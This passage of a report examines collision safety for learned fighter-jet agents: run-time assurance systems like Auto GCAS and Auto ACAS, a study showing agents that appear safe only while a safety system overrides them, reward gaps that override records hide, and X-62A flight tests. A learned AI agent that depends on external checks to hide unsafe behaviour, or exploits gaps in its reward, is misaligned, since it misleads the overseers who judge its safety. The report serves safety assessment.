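$$u \ge A - \frac{\alpha h}{\tau}.$$

The table applies this with $\alpha$ at 1 per second to an agent that has flown straight at its opponent until the distance shown.

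| Distance | Time left | $h$ | Least turn allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | 4.0 s | 1,820 feet | None |
| 4,500 feet | 3.0 s | 805 feet | 0.7 g |
| 3,750 feet | 2.5 s | 406 feet | 4.0 g |
| 3,000 feet | 2.0 s | 80 feet | 7.8 g |
| 2,785 feet | 1.86 s | 0 feet | 9.0 g |
| 2,500 feet | 1.67 s | −97 feet | 10.8 g, which is more than the aircraft can pull |

If the agent commands straight flight at 3,750 feet, the safety system overrides it with a 4 g turn. The system does not intervene if the agent is already turning at 5 g. Gun range begins at 3,000 feet, so this setting rules out the head-on gun attack almost completely. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 lets the agent fly straight until about 2,940 feet, but the turn is then much more sudden.

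A real system would need more margin than this, because an aircraft takes time to roll into a turn and these two would come within about 470 feet of each other just before drawing level. The assumption about the opponent matters more. If the opponent turns equally hard towards the same side, the sideways distance doesn't grow, and no turn by the agent is enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe stricter barriers that must hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. Against an equally agile opponent that wants to collide, such a barrier would have to keep the agent out of head-on passes altogether.

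### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance on piloted fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled wings level and pulled up, at 5 g on the F-16. When that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain on a stored map, the system flies the recovery.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

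The designers ranked the system's requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them unprotected. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted a recovery as free of nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the moment when starting it would leave the aircraft barely scraping the ground.

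The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. According to Air Combat Command, the tests that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for collisions, this would support a failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. The later saves are stronger evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it.

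### Avoiding other aircraft

The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) has a harder task than a system that avoids the ground, because another aircraft may turn. Its record consists of tests rather than collisions prevented in operational use.

The United States and Sweden tested an early version in 2003. The U.S. Air Force reported in *Pilots test collision-avoidance system* that in the first flight with two real F-16s, the aircraft repeatedly approached each other and the system separated them every time. Over the whole programme, FlightGlobal counted 343 "successful" runs in 586 attempts in *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance*. In some of the other 243, the aircraft may never have reached the planned collision course, so the system's failure rate can't be calculated from these figures. One of the test aircraft, a modified F-16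 called VISTA, was later renamed X-62A and flown by learned combat agents.

Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* that the early version of the system had datalink failures, coped badly with rapid changes in geometry and sometimes chose manoeuvres that pilots disliked. Their redesign has nine manoeuvres. Seven roll the aircraft by different amounts and pull 5 g, one pushes the nose down gently, and one continues what the pilot was doing. Each aircraft evaluates three at a time, predicts its path for the next 4.5 seconds and shares the result by datalink. The aircraft then agree on the combination that keeps them furthest apart. In a nearly head-on encounter, the system removes left turns so both aircraft break right. It surrounds each predicted path with a cone of uncertainty and acts when two cones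 touch.

Auto ACAS does not enforce the separation bubble. Pilots in training may legitimately fly 500 feet apart, so Turner and colleagues want the system to act late enough that the aircraft pass closer than that without touching. Two aircraft that each pull 5 g in opposite directions gain about 100 feet of separation in 0.8 seconds and 500 feet in 1.8, not counting the time to roll. Auto ACAS can therefore wait about a second longer than a system that enforces the bubble, and two head-on aircraft come 1,500 feet closer in that time. An agent flying with Auto ACAS alone could break the 500-foot rule on every pass without triggering the system.

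An enemy aircraft would not share its plans by datalink, so Auto ACAS would have to extrapolate its path from radar or position reports, which is less certain. A combat agent would face this case in every real fight.

Lockheed Martin and AFRL have since combined the two systems, so that an aircraft avoiding another one does not dive into the ground. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, projects in *Auto GCAS* that 34 aircraft and 25 pilots would be saved over 15 years. In a release issued after July 2020, AFRL described the combined system as close to entering service.

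### Whether agents come to depend on the safety system

Designers can switch run-time assurance on during training as well as in flight. The agent then never crashes while it learns, but it may not learn to avoid crashing on its own. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without breaking limits on angle or speed. The team trained ten agents with different random seeds in each of 88 set-ups, then tested every agent 100 times with run-time assurance on and 100 times with it off.

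The table compares five ways of training, using one set of results from the study. For these results, the agents docked in two dimensions, used an algorithm that learns from the current policy's own actions, and trained with a safety system that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set. The last two columns give averages per episode.

| Training | Docked, system on | Docked, system off | Steps overridden, system on | Steps breaking a limit, system off |
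|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 of 451 | 132 of 261 |
| Penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1.0 of 763 | 1.1 of 759 |
| Safety system, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Safety system, penalty for each override | 88% | 89% | 1.1 of 710 | 1.2 of 703 |
| Safety system, whose commands the agent learns from as if they were its own | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 | 18 of 18 |

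The third row matters most to anyone who has to approve a combat agent, because the success rate doesn't reveal the problem. With the safety system switched off, these agents docked about as often as before, but they broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps. The safety system had corrected them throughout training without reducing their reward, and they had not learned to respect the limit. A small penalty for each override eliminated nearly all of these violations.

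Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes learn to depend on the safety system. In two-dimensional tests with a different safety system, which simulates its backup manoeuvre in flight, agents trained without a penalty docked 92 per cent of the time with the system on and 34 per cent with it off. Agents trained with a penalty had a smaller drop, from 73 to 46 per cent. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with the system on or off, and on the pendulum neither group became dependent. Even within one set-up, only some random seeds produced dependent agents.

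Overall, training with a penalty and no safety system was the most reliable. Hamilton and colleagues recommend using both when training itself has to be safe, and conclude that a good reward matters more than safe exploration. Because simulated dogfights put no one in danger, designers of combat agents can usually train with the penalty alone and add the safety system afterwards. Applying the results to combat is an extrapolation, since none of the 880 agents had an opponent.

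*Learning When to Act* (2026) presents the agent's use of a safety system more favourably. It trains controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the safety system and its penalty, a simulated quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its target state on one measure, and it could wait only 0.22 seconds between commands, down from 0.28. The experiment removed the system and the penalty together, so the effect of each is unknown. In a variant with a fixed interval between commands, the safety system overrode a pendulum's controller on 80.6 per cent of steps, so most of that controller's safe behaviour came from the override.

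### Gaps that the safety system hides

Run-time assurance is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the reward. Lockheed Martin's aggressive shooter had no reward term for collisions, but a working safety system would still have turned it away before a collision. Designers can also replace the policy without verifying the safety system again. Some limits don't require a prediction. For example, the system can enforce the training rule on angle by stopping the gun from firing outside the permitted angles.

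But a safety limit, like a reward function, covers only the hazards its designers list. A system that tracks aircraft will not steer around the wreckage of a downed one unless its designers thought of debris and its sensors can track it. The system must also predict danger accurately and in time to avoid it. A real monitor would have to do this with late and noisy measurements, without the exact data that the AlphaDogfight agents had. Widening the safety margins to allow for this causes more false alarms, while narrowing them makes the system miss more real dangers.

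Safety limits can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. For example, an aircraft about to hit the ground might pull up and leave its permitted area as a result.

A safety system that works well makes a gap in the reward harder to find. If it prevents every collision, the flight records show none, even though the agent tries to fly into its opponent as often as before. Those attempts are still risky because the safety system can fail. If it fails once in 560 activations, the upper limit calculated from the Auto GCAS tests, an agent that triggers it in one fight out of ten would collide about once in 5,600 fights, compared with about once in 560,000 for an agent that triggers it once in 1,000 fights.

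The Auto GCAS requirements include recording data about every activation. A combat agent needs the same record, along with the command the agent gave and the one that replaced it, so that designers can learn about the policy from each override. If many overrides occur in head-on passes, for example, this suggests that the penalty for close passes is missing or too weak, and the designers can correct it and retrain the agent. Turner and colleagues planned a test mode in which Auto ACAS makes all its calculations and records when it would have acted, but does not move the controls. They wanted to find needless activations. In a simulator, the same mode would also show how each of the agent's dangerous passes would have ended without intervention.

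### Losing a fight to keep the limit

A separation limit can make the agent lose a fight, because an opponent without one can keep shooting after the agent has turned away. An opponent that has worked out the limit could fly straight at the agent to make it turn, then follow it through the turn.

The usual reply is that the limit can differ between training and war. Crewed fighters already work this way. Auto GCAS has a second mode with smaller buffers for low flying, and Turner and colleagues say that Auto ACAS "would not be required for operational missions", because most mid-air collisions happen in training. Lowering the limit from 500 feet to 100 would let the agent shoot until about 1,250 feet and deal 0.41 damage in the pass instead of 0.005. A commander willing to lose a cheap drone might switch the limit off.

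This reply is sound as long as the agent has trained with the limit it will fly under. Banger carried his training habits into a fight without rules, and a policy that learned to fight without a limit has the opposite problem in a training exercise. It will keep starting head-on passes, and the safety system will break off each one after the agent has given up its chance of a better position. The designers could train a separate policy for each setting, or include the current limit in the agent's observations and train one policy for both. They would have to test that single policy at every setting, because a clean record at 500 feet is no evidence of how the agent will fly at 100 feet.

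## What flight tests have shown

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a modified F-16 that helped test an early version of Auto ACAS in 2003. Since December 2022, learned agents have flown it in simulated combat, first against virtual opponents and later against a crewed F-16. Officials report that the agents broke no training rules in the dogfight tests. They have published much less about the agents' rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of this compliance was learned and how much came from other safeguards.

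### From simulation to the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that included the AlphaDogfight Trials, began with agents that flew only in simulation. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), these early agents had not yet trained on combat training rules or on the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe and that the team added one before the live dogfights. An agent that can overload its simulated aircraft without penalty may learn turns that would break up a real one.

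ACE had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next, but the X-62A let the team skip that phase. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers whose agents flew in December 2022: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL. Shield AI had bought Falco's developer, Heron Systems, in 2021.

AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared by ACE and a programme on combat beyond visual range. The agents stayed within the boundaries of the real airspace. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so there was no real opposing aircraft to hit. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not describe.

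### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

The first dogfights between an agent and a human pilot in real aircraft took place over two weeks in September 2023, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced them the following April. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) gives the closest distance as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles an hour. That is probably their closing speed, since each aircraft would then be flying at about 600, and it would have left them 1.1 seconds from impact.

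The closest passes reported from the AlphaDogfight Trials were at about 100 feet. Under that contest's damage formula, an agent that breaks off a head-on attack at 2,000 feet deals only 16 per cent of the damage it would deal by continuing to 500 feet. If the X-62A's simulated gun worked similarly, the agents could gain little from Falco's head-on attack at these distances. The flights therefore tested nose-to-nose passes but not the most dangerous part of the tactic that won the trials.

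Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents. They could disconnect the agent at any time, but Kohler reports they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the flight control laws overnight and flying the new version the next morning. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said the team could also load changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of one agent in the air.

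Hefron declined to say who won, citing national security. He and Valpiani said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. They used "trust" to mean that an agent achieves the aims of the fight while following the norms that human pilots learn. This standard is much broader than the win rate that Heron and Lockheed Martin had used to choose their AlphaDogfight entries.

### Training rules inside and outside the agents

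Valpiani said "there were no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign, according to The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. The published accounts suggest that this was partly because the agents had learned to follow the rules and partly because something outside the agents stopped them from breaking the rules.

In a statement quoted in Flying magazine, DARPA referred to new methods to "train and test" agents' compliance with collision avoidance and combat training rules. DARPA didn't specify in the statement whether the training used a penalty in the reward, a separate limit on violations or some other method.

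Every ACE agent flies the X-62A through a separate software framework written by Johns Hopkins APL. APL says that it implemented training rules and safety protocols while building the framework, and that its team monitored those rules in software before Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew as a passenger in May 2024. APL doesn't say whether the framework could change an unsafe command or only report it. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, which an official quoted by AFRL credits with letting engineers fly updated agents within hours.

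The most specific account comes from a blog post by a developer, Shield AI. *Autonomy for the World* lists "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions under which pilots break off a practice fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, twice the separation bubble. To qualify for live flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it started on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls.

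Shield AI aimed for "near-zero safety violations", which allows for some, but it gives no count of violations in simulation. The company hasn't published its reward function, and neither DARPA nor the other developers appear to have published theirs, so it is unclear whether any of the agents lost reward for passing too close to another aircraft.

An agent can look safe only because a safety system is protecting it, as in the spacecraft-docking experiments described earlier. The ACE developers could check for this problem by flying their agents in simulation without any outside protection and counting violations. Kohler's statement about the safety switch covers only what the pilots did, not how often automatic protections acted.

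The reports on Kendall's flight also show that the public record is imprecise. Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against...* that the two aircraft raced "within 1,000 feet of each other". Read literally, that would break Shield AI's limit, but it may equally be a reporter's round number for a pass at the limit. Only the flight data could show which is correct.

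### What people noticed in the air

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". Shield AI reports that in early test flights, pilots found that its agent closed too aggressively when coming in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the opponent. Engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

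The company doesn't publish the rule's numbers either. Suppose it allowed one foot per second of closing speed for every ten feet of distance. At 2,000 feet, the agent could close at 200 feet per second, which would leave ten seconds before impact. A head-on pass at 1,500 feet per second would break the rule at 15,000 feet, long before the agent came into gun range. Such a rule can't have applied in every situation, because the X-62A flew nose-to-nose passes. It more likely applied when the agent was chasing an opponent from behind, as Lockheed Martin's "too close" penalty did.

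In Have Remy, a 2025 project at the Test Pilot School, students worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents that evade missiles, and they flew at least five of the agents on the X-62A that autumn. To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull. Aerospace America reports that one agent, flown with flight test engineer James Wang in the front seat, instead banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive.

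The manoeuvre may have been a good way to avoid the missile. It may also have come from a reward that did not penalise negative g, like the first reward of the upset recovery agent described earlier. The project's participants have not published the reward, so both explanations remain possible. The turn might be harmless on an uncrewed aircraft if the airframe could stand the load.

A simulator could have exposed both behaviours. Its logs contain closing speeds and loads, so anyone who had thought to set limits on them would have found the violations. In these cases, flight helped mainly because the people aboard felt uneasy or sick. A simulator reproduces only the faults its designers know about, so others may show up only in the air, such as delays in the real controls or a sensor that loses its target against a bright sky.

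### Missiles, infrared sensors and ordinary F-16s

Have Remy also tested how well behaviour learned in simulation carries over to flight. The developers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied physics, hoping the real aircraft's physics would fall within that range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators and then to about half a dozen flights. In a February 2026 press release that The Aviationist quotes, Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". The release also mentions new algorithms that monitor how closely an agent in flight reproduces its simulated performance, but doesn't explain how they work.

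Designers could start a simulation from the conditions recorded in flight and compare the two paths. If the simulator predicts a pass at 600 feet and the aircraft passes at 450, simulated separations can be wrong by at least 150 feet, and the designers can widen the safety margin. A close match would suggest that the simulator is accurate, but it wouldn't reveal a gap in the reward function. An agent that had learned to pass an unsafe 100 feet from its opponent would also match closely if it did the same in flight.

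In April 2026, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find another aircraft. El Cronista reports that an agent used live data from a sensor pod to guide the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. The figures come from Lockheed Martin.

Agents have since flown F-16s from the ordinary fleet. Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, describes a kit that connects an agent to the F-16's flight controls and sensors without altering the aircraft's core software. An agent first controlled one of these aircraft in July 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Taylor (2026), in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*, says a pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use the aircraft to test several agents at once, which raises the risk that friendly aircraft will collide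 with each other as well as with opponents.

Sweden's Saab has also flown an agent in its Gripen E fighter. According to Airforce Technology, the flights covered scenarios beyond visual range and did not need a dedicated experimental aircraft. Saab says it builds in safety and control from the start of development. An agent fighting at such distances has little opportunity to come near its opponent, so these flights would not show whether the reward penalises close passes.

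The table compares what these flights can say about collisions.

| Flights | Task | Opponent | Safety results in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Dogfights and fights beyond visual range | Simulated | Agents kept to airspace boundaries; no major issues |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Dogfights | Crewed F-16 | No training-rule violations; pilots never used the safety switch |
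| X-62A, autumn 2025 | Evading missiles | Simulated missiles | Crew took over if an agent exceeded safety parameters; no count given |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Intercepts with an infrared sensor | Crewed T-38 | None |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | First flights under an agent's control | None reported | None |
| Gripen E | Fights beyond visual range | Not described | None |

Only the 2023 dogfights, and the similar flights that followed them, put an agent in a close fight with another real aircraft.

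### What a few dozen clean flights can establish

By the $3/n$ rule used earlier, 21 flights without a violation would be compatible with a violation in as many as one flight in seven. Each flight contained several engagements, but the public accounts don't include the number. If each flight had ten independent engagements, 210 engagements without a violation would still allow a rate of 1 in 70. At ten engagements per flight, it would take 30,000 flights without a collision to show a collision rate below 1 in 100,000 engagements.

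Even these limits are too generous to the agents, because some of the 21 flights had no real opponent, and the team flew several agents and kept changing them. The team made a hundred thousand lines of software changes over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Some of those changes were to the aircraft's own software, but no single policy produced the clean record. According to Copp, about two dozen similar flights had followed the first dogfight by May 2024, which would not change this assessment much.

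The human opponents also helped prevent violations of the separation rule. A pilot in a practice fight follows the rule too and will turn away if the agent doesn't, so an agent that never gave way could fly dozens of fights without a violation. To detect this, testers would have to determine which aircraft turned first and how far apart the two would have passed if the pilot had held his course. They could calculate this from the flight data without asking a pilot to do so.

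Flight tests are more informative when testers use them to check the simulator or to challenge a particular limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of the second kind, flown on the X-62A in September 2024 with software that enforces limits of the barrier type described earlier. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the software passed all 14 test points. These flights are stronger evidence for the safety system than 14 routine flights would be. However, they didn't involve a learned agent, which might approach a limit in ways a pilot would not think to try.

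### Opponents that share their position

Browne, Harp and colleagues (2025), a group of officers that includes test pilots, make the best-argued criticism of the X-62A flights. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, an article in the Air Force journal *Æther*, they argue that the service is moving too fast towards autonomous combat aircraft. They say that such aircraft struggle to make sense of their surroundings, that simple tricks can defeat them, and that the data needed to train them for a real war can't exist in peacetime.

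Browne and colleagues point out that the X-62A's agents controlled the aircraft only during set portions of a flight. The agents could not take off, set up a fight, end it safely or land. They could dogfight only if the opposing aircraft sent them an uninterrupted feed of high-quality data about itself. The Air Force had claimed that Kendall and the safety pilot did not touch the controls at any point during the May 2024 flight. Browne and colleagues say this was untrue and that the public affairs office corrected its release after they asked about it. The claim also appears in Hatch and Kozaitis's version, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

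The test community does not really dispute the point about data. Search, a test pilot, writes that the agent received all the data it needed from the adversary, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might supply megabits per second. He adds that the X-62A had not faced contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. He proposes a simple, open training environment in which researchers can quickly change the sensors, threats and task.

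This criticism also applies to the safety record, because the agents kept their distance from an aircraft that constantly reported its position. Any monitor that enforced separation could use the same data. Against an enemy, the agents and the monitor would have to estimate its position, and a penalty for passing within 500 feet is of limited use to an agent that misjudges the distance by 300 feet.

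An enemy that had studied a combat agent could look for gaps in its reward function. If the agent had learned to press every head-on attack, for example, the enemy could sacrifice a cheap drone to destroy it. Browne and colleagues cite a case from the board game Go, in which KataGo, a program that plays at a superhuman level, lost more than 97 per cent of its games against a strategy designed to exploit its weaknesses.

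Browne and colleagues go further and call these problems closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles. The infrared intercepts of April 2026 weaken that claim, because an agent worked from a real sensor less than a year after their article. But most of the problem remains unsolved. Following a single T-38 is much easier than fighting an opponent that jams sensors and releases decoys, and the press report doesn't say that the T-38 tried to escape.

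ACE's officials had given a partial reply in April 2024, before the article appeared. Gray told Kohler that dogfighting "was the problem to solve so we could start testing" such systems in the air. If so, supplying the opponent's position was a reasonable way to begin, because it let the team test an agent's flying separately from its sensors. Browne and colleagues quote Kendall's remark that the agent had "roughly an even fight", but because the agent was given its opponent's position, neither that remark nor the clean record is evidence that an agent is ready for combat.

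### What official rules require of testing

In April 2024, Valpiani said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The X-62A and the VENOM F-16s can fly without such a pathway partly because a pilot on board can disconnect the agent. The uncrewed combat aircraft that the Air Force plans to buy will have no pilot on board to do this.

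The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against adversaries that adapt. The tests must look for unanticipated behaviour. If developers change the system after operational testing, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work. An agent that engineers retrained overnight, as in ACE, would therefore need new tests before it flew with a fielded weapon. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them.

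The directive covers how the weapon behaves but sets no rules for reward functions, so developers decide how to train it. It mainly addresses unintended engagements, in which a weapon damages people or objects that its operators did not mean to target. These include friendly fire, and would include a drone attack on a missile site that its operator had ruled out. A collision with the intended opponent fits the definition poorly and is more naturally a flight safety issue, the area in which Valpiani found no route to certification. Realistic tests could still expose a missing collision penalty if the testers measured separation and the opponent did not always turn away first.
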